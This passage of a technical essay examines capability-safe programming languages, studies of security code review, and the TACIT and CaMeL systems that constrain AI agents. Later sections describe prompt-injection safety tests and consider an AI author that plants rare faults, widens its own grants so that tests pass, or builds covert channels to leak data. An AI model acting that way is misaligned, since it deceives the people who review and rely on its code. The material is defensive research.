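It also provides little direct evidence about capability safety. The planted bugs were in the file that keeps track of where the voter is in the ballot and what the voter has chosen. This code has to be able to change the voter's selections. In Joe-E, it would have needed a capability to do so, and a bug could have misused that capability in the same way. Joe-E could have helped with a different question, such as whether the code that plays sounds could alter a vote.

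Still, the argument for capability-safe languages depends on a person reading a small amount of important code, and Pvote is a reason to worry about that step. The `Purse` class has only about 20 lines, but a reviewer who overlooks one missing test in `takeFrom` will approve a currency that players can counterfeit. Checking which references a main program hands out is probably easier than checking the logic of a ballot, because the question is narrower and the reviewer knows what a bad answer looks like. Yee's experiment did not test how well reviewers check references.

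### Counting the lines that matter

Miller suggested measuring the trusted computing base for a particular property by checking, for each line, whether someone could break the property by changing that line alone. The lines where this is possible make up the base.

Suppose a program consists of the 3,000-line invoice module and 200 lines that start it and pass it what it needs, and the property to check is that no invoice leaves the computer. In ordinary Python, the property depends on all 3,200 lines, because a programmer could add an upload to almost any of them. In a capability-safe language, no change to the module can cause an upload if the module holds no reference that leads to the network. The property then depends only on the other 200 lines, since one of them could pass the module a connection or send out its results. In both cases, it also depends on the compiler, runtime system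 and tamed library.

How much code a reviewer must read depends on the property being checked. To check that every invoice shows the right total, a reviewer would have to read much of the 3,000-line module, whatever language it is written in. Similarly, to check that Pvote records what the voter chose, a reviewer would have to read a large part of `Navigator.py`.

The test is useful because it distinguishes the size of a program from the amount of it a reviewer must trust. It also catches a program that passes a verifier but gives every module an all-powerful `Context` object, since a single changed line anywhere could then use the network. But the result depends on what the reviewer assumes about the rest of the code. If someone adds a method to `Purse` that returns its `Currency`, nothing bad happens until other code calls it. A reviewer worried about hostile players should assume that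 one of them will, and count the line.

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have few lines to check, as the Pvote reviewers did with only 100 lines to search.

### How well reviewers find security flaws

Larger experiments in ordinary languages have produced results consistent with the Pvote review. In one of them, published as *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The research team included Finifter, Mettler and Wagner of the Joe-E group. None of the developers found all seven vulnerabilities, and those with more experience were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that their results differed partly because some reported problems more readily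 than others.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) examines a common fault in which a program accepts outside data without checking it properly. This can let an attacker insert commands into a database query. The researchers asked 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review code containing the fault. Many who missed it at first found it after being warned that it was there, but 60 participants (41%) still could not. Participants did better when the code made a possible attack easy to see.

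A reviewer's instructions make a large difference to what they find. In *Less Is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues divided 150 developers into groups and asked some of them to focus on security. Those developers were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the checklist matched the change they were reviewing and the faults in it.

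A list of which modules can reach the network would remind a reviewer to think about security, and the experiment suggests that such a reminder helps a lot. But the list would also resemble a tailored checklist, which added nothing in the experiment. The hope is that the list does more than direct the reviewer's attention as a checklist does, because a reliable limit on authority lets the reviewer leave some of the code unread.

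The order in which reviewers read files also matters. Most review tools list the files in a change alphabetically. For *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues planted two faults in different files and switched the order of the files for half of their 106 participants. The odds of finding one fault were 64% lower when its file came last, while the other was equally easy to find in either position. Reviewers of a capability-safe program could reduce this problem by starting with the code that hands out capabilities, which they can identify in advance.

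All of these experiments used fairly small pieces of code, and online participants have less at stake than people reviewing their own company's product, so the absolute detection rates may not carry over to a workplace. The basic finding probably will, because experienced people missed known faults in code they had every opportunity to read, in one experiment after another.

### The comparison nobody has made

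No controlled study appears to have compared code review with and without capability safety. The case that these languages make review easier rests on the proofs, worked examples such as `Purse`, and the experience of a small group of people, many of whom worked together.

Finifter and Wagner came closest to testing the argument in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011). They counted the vulnerabilities in nine versions of the same web application, which different teams had written in Java, Perl and PHP. They found no relationship between the language and the number of vulnerabilities, though nine programs may have been too few to reveal anything but a large effect. None of the three languages is capability-safe, and the study didn't measure how easily reviewers could find the vulnerabilities.

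Their other main finding was that protection usually worked when a framework applied it automatically, but helped little when programmers had to remember to apply it themselves. This is more encouraging for the designers of Joe-E, because its verifier automatically rejects a mutable static field whether or not anybody was thinking about security. But programmers still have to remember to divide a program's authority sensibly.

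Researchers could test the argument directly by writing one program in both Java and Joe-E and planting the same faults in each version. Some faults would give a module access it should not have, and others would misuse access that it needs, as in Pvote. Reviewers would say which modules could reach the network or change a certain file, and the researchers would record the reviewers' time and mistakes. If the argument is right, the Joe-E reviewers should answer these questions faster and more accurately, but have little or no advantage on the faults that misuse legitimate access.

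Running the experiment fairly would be harder. The verifier would reject some of the planted faults before any reviewer saw them, and the researchers would have to decide whether to count these rejections as successes for the language. A good Joe-E program also has a different structure from a typical Java one, so part of any improvement might come from better design, which a careful team could achieve in Java too. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need a third version with the structure of the Joe-E program but without the verifier's guarantees. They would also have to teach the reviewers to follow capabilities through a program and check whether a few hours of training were enough.

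## Which faults remain when a program's authority is limited?

A module that holds only the capabilities it needs can still harm the people who rely on it. Miller, in *A Taxonomy of Security Issues for understanding language-based security and modularity*, sorts such harms into three traditional groups. Bob violates integrity if he steals Alice's money, availability if he prevents her from spending it, and confidentiality if he works out her secret balance.

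Miller argues that an object-capability language can strongly protect integrity at every scale, from single objects to programs on different machines, because integrity depends on which code can cause which effects. The language protects confidentiality only partly, and it cannot protect availability at all between pieces of code that run in the same thread. These properties are fairly independent. For example, anyone can see every computation on the public blockchain Ethereum, so programs there can keep no secrets, but they still protect people's balances.

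Even strong integrity protection does not prevent errors within a program's authority, because it only stops code from causing effects outside that authority.

### Wrong results

This method passes the Joe-E verifier:

```
static int tax(int amount, TaxRate rate) {
    return amount * rate.getPercent() / 10;
}
```

It is a pure function and holds no capability, but it charges ten times too much tax because it should divide by 100.

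Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program may give wrong results or leak the data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for wrong results short of certifying the program, but noted that they leave the customer with evidence, which a leak usually does not.

The best reply in the capability literature is that limited authority limits where an error can spread. In his thesis on E, Miller explains that if a program consists of defensively consistent objects, corruption spreads mainly from an object to the clients that rely on it. The faulty `tax` method makes every invoice wrong, but a faulty invoice module cannot make `tax` return wrong results to the payroll module. Reviewers should therefore check results most carefully in code that many other parts of the program use.

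### The confused deputy

A trusted component can also use its authority for the wrong purpose. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the billing records. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

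Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, the user and the operating system's special permission, and could not specify which one it meant to use. Checking file names would not have been a good solution. Refusing every name in the compiler's own directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would have needed an update whenever someone added another. Tymshare instead let programs choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

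With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file and receives another reference from the user:

```
void compile(Source program, OutputFile debug) {
    statistics.add(program.summary());
    debug.write(program.warnings());
}
```

A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler. The compiler uses each reference for a single purpose, so it cannot confuse the user's authority with its own.

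Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, acknowledge that removing ambient authority makes confused deputies avoidable without ruling them out. Suppose an archive holds every customer's invoices and offers this method:

```
String fetch(int invoiceNumber) {
    return allInvoices.read(invoiceNumber);
}
```

If an archive looks up invoices by number, anyone with a reference to it can read any invoice by guessing its number. The number only identifies the invoice, and the archive supplies the authority to read it. A safer archive would give each customer an object that reaches only that customer's invoices. Reviewers can look for the same fault wherever a trusted component takes a name or number from a client and looks it up using its own capability.

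### Grants wider than the task needs

In this line, a main program gives the invoice module a folder of company documents, although the module needs only one template:

```
Invoice invoice = new Invoice(companyFolder, outFile);
```

The verifier accepts the line because it has no information about what the module is for. Tests will pass too, and the excess authority may do no harm for years, until a bug or a hostile update uses it.

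A grant can also last too long. Miller and Shapiro note that a capability by itself gives full, permanent access to its object. A module that needs the customer list once, to import some addresses, can keep reading it for as long as it holds the reference.

Some grants of authority become excessive later. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received permission to write in its directory. Similarly, if someone adds a `delete` method to a class, every module that already holds one of its objects may gain the power to delete. A reviewer who looks only at the changed class would miss this.

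The facets that Mettler and colleagues recommend are one remedy. It also helps that Joe-E code starts with no access to outside resources. If a module has more access than it needs, some line of the program must have granted it, and a reviewer can find that line. But the reviewer still has to know what the module needs.

### Data in a permitted output

A module that handles private data and has a legitimate reason to send something out can include the private data in what it sends. In Lampson's example, the owner of a program has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the amount on it could encode some of the customer's data.

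One remedy is to restrict the form of the bill. If a bill can take *N* different values, it carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information. A whole number from 1 to 1,000 carries about 10 bits, too few for a customer's address. But 1,000 such bills could carry about 10,000 bits, or a little over a kilobyte.

Lampson's stronger remedy, masking, lets the customer determine what goes into the output. The owner publishes the method for calculating the price, and the customer or a trusted intermediary works out the bill. For example, if the supplier of the invoice module charges for each invoice, the main program can count the invoices and report the total itself, so the module needs no connection to its supplier. Masking is less useful for a module whose job is to choose the output, such as one that writes letters to customers.

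Capabilities control whether a module can use an output but not which data it sends there. Mettler and colleagues consider information-flow techniques better suited to policies about where data may go, and capabilities better suited to controlling side effects. Jif, another language based on Java, lets programmers label each variable and checks many of the restrictions on labeled data before the program runs. Researchers have also begun to apply information-flow control to AI agents.

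### Timing and other covert channels

A program can also send information through a covert channel, Lampson's term for something that nobody intended for communication. For example, one program can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another can observe the changes in speed. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes such channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs does not necessarily remove them.

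Miller uses "covert channel" only for deliberate signals and calls accidental ones side channels. An encryption routine has a side channel if it takes slightly longer with some keys than with others. The best-known side channels are Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws made public in 2018. They leak more within a process than between processes.

Boundaries between objects cannot stop code from varying how long it takes to run, so Miller's remedy is to keep other code from measuring that time. Hardened JavaScript can withhold the clock and other changing inputs from a module. Many libraries, such as parsers and formatters, only turn an input into an output and don't need a clock. But it is impractical to remove every source of timing information from programs that communicate with users or a network.

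Withholding the clock from the invoice module prevents it from reading timing signals, but it can still send them by delaying certain invoices, which someone outside the program could notice. The reviewer therefore also has to consider who can measure how long the module takes.

Closing every covert channel may be impractical. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, a 1975 paper by Steven Lipner concluded that a system could close channels through storage and permitted outputs with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels appeared to slow the system unreasonably. Lampson had suggested the less demanding goal of limiting how much information covert channels could carry.

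Covert channels do not undermine a reviewer's conclusions about integrity. Miller explains that a correct program acts only on information it receives through channels in the language's specification. A reviewer checking whether the invoice module could change the payroll file can therefore ignore covert channels such as timing.

### Memory and processor time

This loop needs no capability:

```
while (true) { }
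```

Code with limited authority can still run without stopping, which blocks everything else in the same thread. Mettler and colleagues chose not to limit computation in Joe-E because they thought that preventing code from using up processor time or memory might be too difficult in practice.

Memory is hard to control because ordinary operations, such as joining two pieces of text, use some of it without an explicit request. Miller points out that any proof that a function will finish with the right answer therefore depends on an unstated condition, "given enough memory". Any other function in the same memory space can use up the memory, so no object can guarantee service to its clients, however carefully it is written.

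Limits are more practical for larger units, such as processes or the vats that E and Waterken use to group objects. An endless loop in one vat does not have to stop the others. The system can stop a process that runs for too long, but a time limit will sometimes stop work that was merely slow.

Miller considers weaker protection of availability acceptable in many situations, because people notice when a program stops, but corrupted data can mislead them for a long time. E's designers followed this priority, so an object that cannot do its job should fail visibly instead of returning a wrong answer. Miller does not recommend E for systems where continuing to run matters more than staying consistent.

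### Errors beneath the program

An error in the compiler, runtime or tamed library can give every module authority that no programmer granted, as happened with mistakes in E's taming list and escapes from Caja.

Java's generic types could easily lead to such an error. A programmer can declare a read-only array in Joe-E as `ConstArray<String>`, but Java does not guarantee that it contains only strings when the program runs. If the verifier relied on the declaration, it could treat the array as immutable even though it held an object that other code could change. `ImmutableArray` therefore checks the elements themselves.

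Mettler and colleagues would like tools that check taming decisions or make them automatically. Any library class that already obeys Joe-E's rules would be safe to allow, but they expect only a small fraction of Java's classes to do so, and people would still have to judge the rest.

Another answer is to run the capability-safe program in a restricted process, which limits what an attack can reach if it escapes the language. Miller notes that attackers have rarely broken the basic separation between processes, whereas boundaries inside a process have proved much harder to get right. Miller also argues that boundaries at several levels multiply the reduction in risk. If one attack in 100 got past the language and one in 100 got past the process, only one in 10,000 would get past both. This assumes that the two fail independently, but a single processor flaw can weaken both.

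### Can capabilities be confined and revoked?

Critics have long objected that capability systems cannot revoke access once they have granted it, and cannot confine a program, because the program can pass its capabilities to others. Miller and colleagues reply that both objections are true if capabilities work like physical keys that people can copy and give to anyone. In an object-capability system, however, Alice can give Bob a capability only if she already has a reference to Bob.

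W. E. Boebert made an influential argument against confinement in 1984. Suppose a military computer has programs and storage at two levels, secret and top secret. Information may move from secret to top secret, but not back. The secret program can write to the secret storage, and the top-secret program can read from it. Boebert pointed out that the secret program could store its own write capability in the secret storage. The top-secret program could then read that capability and use it to copy top-secret data into the secret storage.

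This attack requires a system that lets programs store capabilities wherever they can store data. Miller and colleagues accept that it works against any system that cannot distinguish the two, such as one where a capability is simply a secret number and the designers have added no further protection. E and most other capability systems do distinguish them. Miller and Shapiro answer Boebert with a short E program that works roughly like this:

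```
var latest :int := 0
def sender { to put(n :int) { latest := n } }
def receiver { to get() { return latest } }
```

The secret program gets only `sender`, and the top-secret program gets only `receiver`, so integers can pass from the secret program to the top-secret one, but nothing can pass back. E also rejects any attempt to send a capability, because a capability is not an integer.

Shapiro and Weber settled the dispute for ordinary communication in 2000 by formally verifying that capability systems can enforce confinement if they control the transfer of data and capabilities separately. Their result does not extend to covert channels. Miller and Shapiro promise confinement only for programs that start in an environment the user controls, because the user cannot remove connections that someone else's running program already has.

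Alice can revoke Bob's access to an object if she gives him a forwarder with an off switch, which Redell described in 1974, instead of a direct reference. The objection about revocation is literally true, because nobody can take back a capability that Bob already holds, but switching off the forwarder ends Bob's access, and Ted's too if Bob has passed it to him. Alice must set up the forwarder before giving Bob any access, and the object behind it must not hand out direct references to itself. She also cannot recall information that Bob has already read.

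Forwarders do make some audits harder, and the answer to the objection about revocation does not change that. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed that a security officer investigating a compromised object should get a list of everyone with access to it. Miller and Shapiro point out that this list would omit Bob, who has permission to use the forwarder but not the object. To find Bob, the officer would have to trace every indirect path to the object and read the code along each one to see what access it actually gives.

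### When the author is an AI system

A capability-safe language gives the same guarantees whoever wrote the code. Miller argues that any misbehavior a program could engage in on purpose could also happen by accident, so intent changes only how likely it is. If the language keeps the invoice module from reaching the network, it does so whatever the author intended. But the author's intent does affect how carefully a reviewer should look for the faults that remain.

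If an AI system is merely mistaken, most of these faults, such as a wrong tax formula or an endless loop, matter about as much as they do with a human author. Excess grants may deserve more attention if the system writes both a module and the main program that supplies the module's capabilities. When the module fails because it lacks a file, the system can easily make the tests pass by giving the module access to the whole folder.

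Researchers at the University of Washington found that web browsers that gave their built-in AI agents fewer permissions were generally safer. They studied agents that act directly, so the finding is only indirect evidence about code that agents write.

Leaks are a much greater concern if the AI system that wrote the program has aims of its own, because it can build a covert channel for a particular recipient, whereas an accidental side channel helps only someone who discovers it. Miller considers deliberate signals much harder to defend against than accidental ones. Permitted outputs also need closer scrutiny, since they can carry far more data than timing can, and the recipient doesn't need a clock to read them.

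Wrong results also become more worrying, because a deliberate fault can appear so rarely that tests miss it. Lampson's point that wrong results leave evidence helps only if someone notices the evidence. Reading the code may not be enough either, as nobody who reviewed Pvote found the hardest planted bug. Gaps in the taming list are more dangerous too, because an author looking for a gap is more likely to find one than a careless author is.

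A dishonest employee poses the same problems, but copies of one AI model may write most of a company's software. A reviewer then cannot assume that modules with different jobs have independent authors. A cautious reviewer should therefore treat modules that can communicate as one module with their combined powers. AI authorship changes the danger from resource exhaustion less, because people will usually notice that a program has stopped, whether or not its author meant it to.

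## Can AI models write useful code in a capability-safe language?

A capability-safe language can limit AI-written software only if AI models can write programs in it that pass its checks and work as intended. The most direct test so far is TACIT, a system built at the Swiss university EPFL by Martin Odersky, the creator of the programming language Scala, and several colleagues. TACIT's AI agents act by submitting short programs in a capability-safe form of Scala 3, and each program runs only if it compiles.

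### How an agent acts through TACIT

Most agents act by calling tools. The model names a tool, such as one that reads files, and supplies the arguments. The software around the model then carries out the call. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces these calls with code. The agent sends Scala code to the TACIT server, which compiles it, runs it and returns the output. If the code does not compile, the agent receives the error messages and can try again. The code can reach files, other programs and the network only through a library that TACIT provides.

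The agent does not have to be written in Scala. TACIT uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so existing agents such as Claude Code can use it. The project's GitHub page (lampepfl, *TACIT*) advises users to turn off the agent's own file, command and network tools, because the agent could otherwise use them to bypass TACIT.

TACIT is designed for a model that may be hostile. Users have to trust the compiler, TACIT's library and the system that runs the code, but not the cloud-hosted model or anything it reads. A document or web page may contain a prompt injection, which is text that someone has planted to make an agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. TACIT does not stop an agent from obeying such text, but any code the agent then submits still has to compile.

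### Capture sets

In E or Joe-E, a reviewer works out what an object can do by following its references. Scala's capture checking, an optional part of the compiler, records much of this in the object's type:

```
val outFile: File^ = File("/billing/out.txt")
val invoice: Invoice^{outFile} = Invoice(outFile)
```

The names in braces are a capture set, which lists the capabilities that a value may use. This invoice can use only `outFile`. The set is an upper limit, so the invoice might never write to the file. A plain `Invoice` holds no capabilities, and an `Invoice^` may hold any. The compiler infers many of these sets, and it rejects a program that uses a value where the declared type allows fewer capabilities than the value holds.

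Function types work the same way:

| Type | Capabilities the function may hold |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | none |
| `String ->{outFile} Unit` | only `outFile` |
| `String => Unit` | any |

A Joe-E method that accepts a `Runnable` might receive an object with almost any authority, and reviewers can't tell how much from the signature. In Scala, the type `Runnable^{log}` limits the object's authority to the log.

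Capture checking also makes capabilities less tedious to pass around. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* explains that a method can declare a capability in a `using` clause, and the compiler then passes it along, so the programmer doesn't have to write it in every call. This removes one reason for putting everything into a single `Context` object. Scala also allows global capabilities, such as one for the console, because any function that uses one has it in its capture set. A reviewer therefore has to read the capture sets as well as a method's arguments.

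### Why a file capability cannot escape its block

To use files, an agent's code asks for a folder and supplies a block of code that may use it:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/billing") {
  val f = access("/billing/out.txt")
  () => f.write("too late")
}
later()
```

Access to the file is supposed to end when the block does. This program tries to keep it by returning a function that writes to the file, then calling that function after the block ends.

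The compiler rejects it because the function's type, `() ->{f} Unit`, includes `f`. The result of `requestFileSystem` can have almost any type, but that type has to make sense outside the block, where `f` does not exist, so the result can't be a function that still holds `f`. The same rule stops the program from returning the file inside a list or storing it in a variable outside the block.

In E, a programmer who wants to be able to end a module's access has to grant it through a forwarder that can be switched off. Scala's compiler, however, guarantees that no code keeps the capability after the block ends, so the programmer doesn't have to remember to revoke it.

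The types don't check file paths. The library checks them as the program runs, and raises an exception if the code asks for something outside the folder it requested. The rule about blocks also doesn't limit which folder the agent may request, and the settings on the project's page in March 2026 included no such limit. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of a later version of that page, describes a list of permitted folders, which defaults to the folder where the server started.

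### Data the agent can process but not read

TACIT's most distinctive feature protects confidential data that an agent has to work with. When the agent's code reads a file that the user has marked as classified, it receives the text in a `Classified[String]` wrapper. The code cannot take the text out and can only call `map`, which applies a function to the text and wraps the result.

TACIT accepts this program, which removes the spaces around a confidential letter:

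```
requestFileSystem("/billing") {
  val letter = readClassified("/billing/secrets/letter.txt")
  val tidy = letter.map(text => text.trim)
  writeClassified("/billing/secrets/tidy.txt", tidy)
}
```

It rejects this one, which tries to copy the letter into an ordinary file:

```
requestFileSystem("/billing") {
  val letter = readClassified("/billing/secrets/letter.txt")
  val copy = access("/billing/public.txt")
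  letter.map(text => copy.write(text))
}
```

The `map` method accepts only a function with an empty capture set, meaning one that holds no capability. In the first program, `text => text.trim` holds none. In the second, the function uses `copy`, so its type is `String ->{copy} Unit` and `map` does not accept it. A function that printed the letter would fail too, since printing also requires a capability.

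Some tasks, such as summarizing a confidential contract, need more than trimming. For these, the agent's code can pass the wrapped text to a second AI model that the user trusts, perhaps one running on the user's own computer. The summary it returns is also wrapped. If the code prints the summary, the user sees it on a separate channel, while the agent sees only `Classified(****)`. The contract stays confidential only if the second model does not keep what it reads for later requests, and the types cannot guarantee that.

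The wrapper protects only files that somebody has marked as classified. *Safe Scala*, an introduction by VirtusLab, a company that helps develop Scala, warns against marking too many, since an agent that can't read emails or documents is much less useful. The wrapper also keeps data secret but doesn't stop it from being overwritten. Code can wrap any text and write it over a classified file, such as the list of keys accepted for logging in to a computer. The later version of TACIT has a setting that forbids such writes, but it is off by default.

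### Safe mode and the code people still have to check

Ordinary Scala has features that would defeat capture checking. A type cast, for example, can make the compiler treat a value as a different type, which might have an empty capture set. Agent code therefore has to compile in safe mode, which forbids unchecked casts, reflection and several other ways around the type system. In *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*, Mazur announced safe mode as an experimental compiler feature for code from agents and other untrusted sources. Capture checking is also experimental, though Scala's developers expect to make it stable soon.

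Safe mode needs taming, as Joe-E did. According to Scala's *Safe Mode*, the compiler contains a list of the parts of the standard library that safe code may use. The list excludes the global printing functions. For other libraries, safe code can call only those that also compile in safe mode or that a programmer has marked `@assumeSafe`. The compiler does not check that marked code is safe. The documentation gives the example of a mail function that asks the user for confirmation before each message. If the programmer wrote the function correctly, safe code can send mail only by calling it. Agent code cannot use `@assumeSafe`, so a reviewer can search for the mark to find code that needs careful reading.

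Unlike Joe-E, safe mode does not restrict how programs catch serious errors. Scala's developers thought it too cumbersome to track every possible division by zero or memory shortage in the types. Code that calls an untrusted function can instead wrap the call so that any exception becomes an ordinary value. As in Joe-E, exceptions cannot carry capabilities.

Odersky and colleagues' first release of TACIT searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns of text, an approach similar to ADsafe's list of forbidden names, and did not use the compiler's safe mode. The published experiments may have relied on this text search. The later version can also apply the compiler's rules. Odersky and various collaborators, including others who built TACIT, have used proof checkers to prove the basic theory of capture checking sound, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode itself has not yet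 been proved sound.

### The safety test

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would leak secrets from a small software project in which one folder held passwords for online services, a database and confidential documents. The researchers wrote 12 legitimate tasks, such as listing the features described in a README file or summarizing a confidential incident report, and combined each with 10 prompt injections. Some injections were disguised as system messages, and others contained ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files. In another 11 trials, the user's own request was malicious and there was no injection. The user asked for secrets outright in five of these trials and gave a false reason in the other six, such as an emergency password change.

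This gave each model 131 trials in each of two modes. The secret files arrived in the `Classified` wrapper in one mode and as ordinary text in the other. A trial counted as safe if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | With wrapper | Without: 120 injection trials | Without: 11 malicious requests | Without: all 131 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% safe | 100% | 81.8% | 98.5% |
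| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% safe | 97.5% | 27.3% | 91.6% |

With the wrapper, neither model leaked any secrets. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Ten of those 13 leaks came from the malicious requests, so most of the measured benefit depends on only 11 requests, all written by TACIT's developers. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections without the wrapper, so those trials could not show that the wrapper made it safer.

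The perfect score also does not rule out occasional leaks, since a true leak rate of 1 or 2% could plausibly produce none in 131 trials, even if the trials were independent. The argument from types is a better reason to trust the wrapper because it applies to any program that compiles. The test mainly shows that the implementation had no obvious holes. Its attacks tried to persuade an agent to leak, whereas researchers broke Caja and ADsafe by studying the translator or library for mistakes. Odersky and colleagues do not report a similar attempt on TACIT.

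The wrapper did not reduce the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed. Sonnet completed 99.2% with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues think the large difference for Sonnet may come from their setup. Without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of time or steps, and when it noticed an injection, it sometimes stopped to warn the user instead of completing the task.

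They name several dangers that TACIT does not address, most of them familiar from older capability languages. The agent's code can still produce wrong results. It can also leak information through timing, for example by making `map` take longer when a secret has a certain value. If the user lets the agent run other programs, the compiler cannot control what those programs do. An agent that may run Python could write and run a Python script, so they advise users to permit only a few specific commands and to run TACIT inside a sandbox.

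### Did the restrictions make agents less useful?

A second set of tests compared agents that wrote Scala for TACIT with agents that called tools in the usual way. The first benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. An agent might have to change a flight or process a return while following the company's rules. Three models attempted each task ten times.

| Model | Airline, tools | Airline, Scala | Retail, tools | Retail, Scala |
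|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

All three did better with Scala, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The smallest gains could be chance, but together the results make a large loss unlikely. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to the compiler's error messages and to each method returning a clearly typed object instead of loosely structured text.

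The agents rarely had trouble with the language. Depending on the model and domain, between 0.3% and 7.9% of the snippets had to be retried, usually only once or twice. Common mistakes were unrelated to capabilities, such as forgetting that a value might be `null` or writing a dollar sign where Scala treats it as the start of a variable name.

This benchmark did not demand much of capture checking, however. The methods that the agents called had signatures like this one:

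```
def cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation
```

The signatures that Odersky and colleagues list for the airline and the shop contain no capture sets. The agents mostly had to write ordinary Scala that called ready-made methods.

The other benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, contains 300 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Odersky and colleagues tested only MiniMax M2.5 on it. The model fixed 41.7% of the bugs through TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five bugs. They suggest that fixing such bugs depends on command-line habits that are less natural to express through TACIT's library.

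### A comparison with CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also protects agents by making them write code. It uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the user's policies. An injection in an email can change a value that the second model extracts, such as an address, but it cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL's designers call the labels capabilities, although they are records attached to data and do not themselves give a program the power to act.

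CaMeL follows data while a program runs, and TACIT checks what code can do before it runs. Checking in advance lets TACIT's agents use loops, recursion and functions they define themselves, whereas CaMeL's agents cannot define functions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes the use of Python because features such as reflection make programs hard to control, and recommends a dedicated language with the labels built into its types. TACIT's design is similar but uses an existing language.

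Odersky and colleagues compared the two systems on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and prompt injections in four domains. They ran TACIT themselves and took CaMeL's results from its designers' paper. The table shows the share of tasks that each system completed:

| Model | Domain | CaMeL | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% |
| | Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| | Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% |
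| | Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini (high) | Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| | Workspace | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| | Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| | Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials. The attack on TACIT arguably should not have counted. The user wanted to book a hotel, and an attacker had put an advertisement for another hotel in its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack because the quoted text included the other hotel's name.

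TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in six of the eight rows, though Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' usefulness as comparable. With o4-mini, TACIT was 28 points behind on office work and 21 points behind on Slack, a messaging service. It has a large lead in one row because CaMeL completed almost no travel tasks with Gemini, which suggests a problem with that combination.

The `Classified` wrapper may explain part of TACIT's lower scores. In these tests, nearly every email, message and file arrived in this wrapper, so the agent had to write code to process text it could not see. If a function inside `map` raised an exception, TACIT also hid the error message from the agent in case it revealed the data, and the user received an empty answer. The agents' instructions warn them about this at length.

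According to those instructions, side effects inside `map` also happen immediately, and the listed method for sending money requires no capability. So in this test the compiler apparently did not stop code from acting on classified data inside `map`, although it did in the safety test. The AgentDojo results are therefore weak evidence of how useful agents would be under the strict rule.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose less usefulness as models get better at planning and writing code. The same may be true of TACIT, which depends on the same skills.

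### Scripts that run once and software that people keep

TACIT checks short scripts that an agent writes, so that nobody needs to read them. The server runs each script, and usually nobody looks at it again. An audit instead concerns software that people keep for years, extend and depend on, and its aim is to reduce how much of that code reviewers have to read.

The SWE-bench test showed that a model could work on a project through a capability-safe language, but the software it produced was not capability-safe. When an agent used TACIT to fix a Python project, its Scala script opened a file and wrote corrected Python into it. The compiler checked the script but treated the Python as plain text, so anyone who later ran the repaired project ran ordinary Python with all its ambient authority.

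TACIT's agents also did not have to design a program. People had already written the difficult part, about 1,000 lines for the library and wrapper and up to a few hundred more for each new domain. Odersky and colleagues expect people to review this code before any agent uses it, even if agents help write it. In a large application, an AI author would have to decide which capabilities each module holds, and a poor decision could stay in the program for years.

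Much of the technique would still be useful for an audit. The compiler can check each part of a program separately, using the types that other parts declare, so the method should handle large programs. The types also give a reviewer information that Joe-E's types leave out. Odersky and colleagues mention an earlier system, Gradient, that used tracked capabilities to protect software against malicious packages, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

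### How TACIT's designers compare Scala with E and Joe-E

In an appendix, Odersky and colleagues consider building a system like TACIT on another language. They object that E and Joe-E rely entirely on runtime checks, and so cannot require that a particular function have no side effects. They write that to do this, these languages would have to track capabilities in types or stop functions from holding any capabilities.

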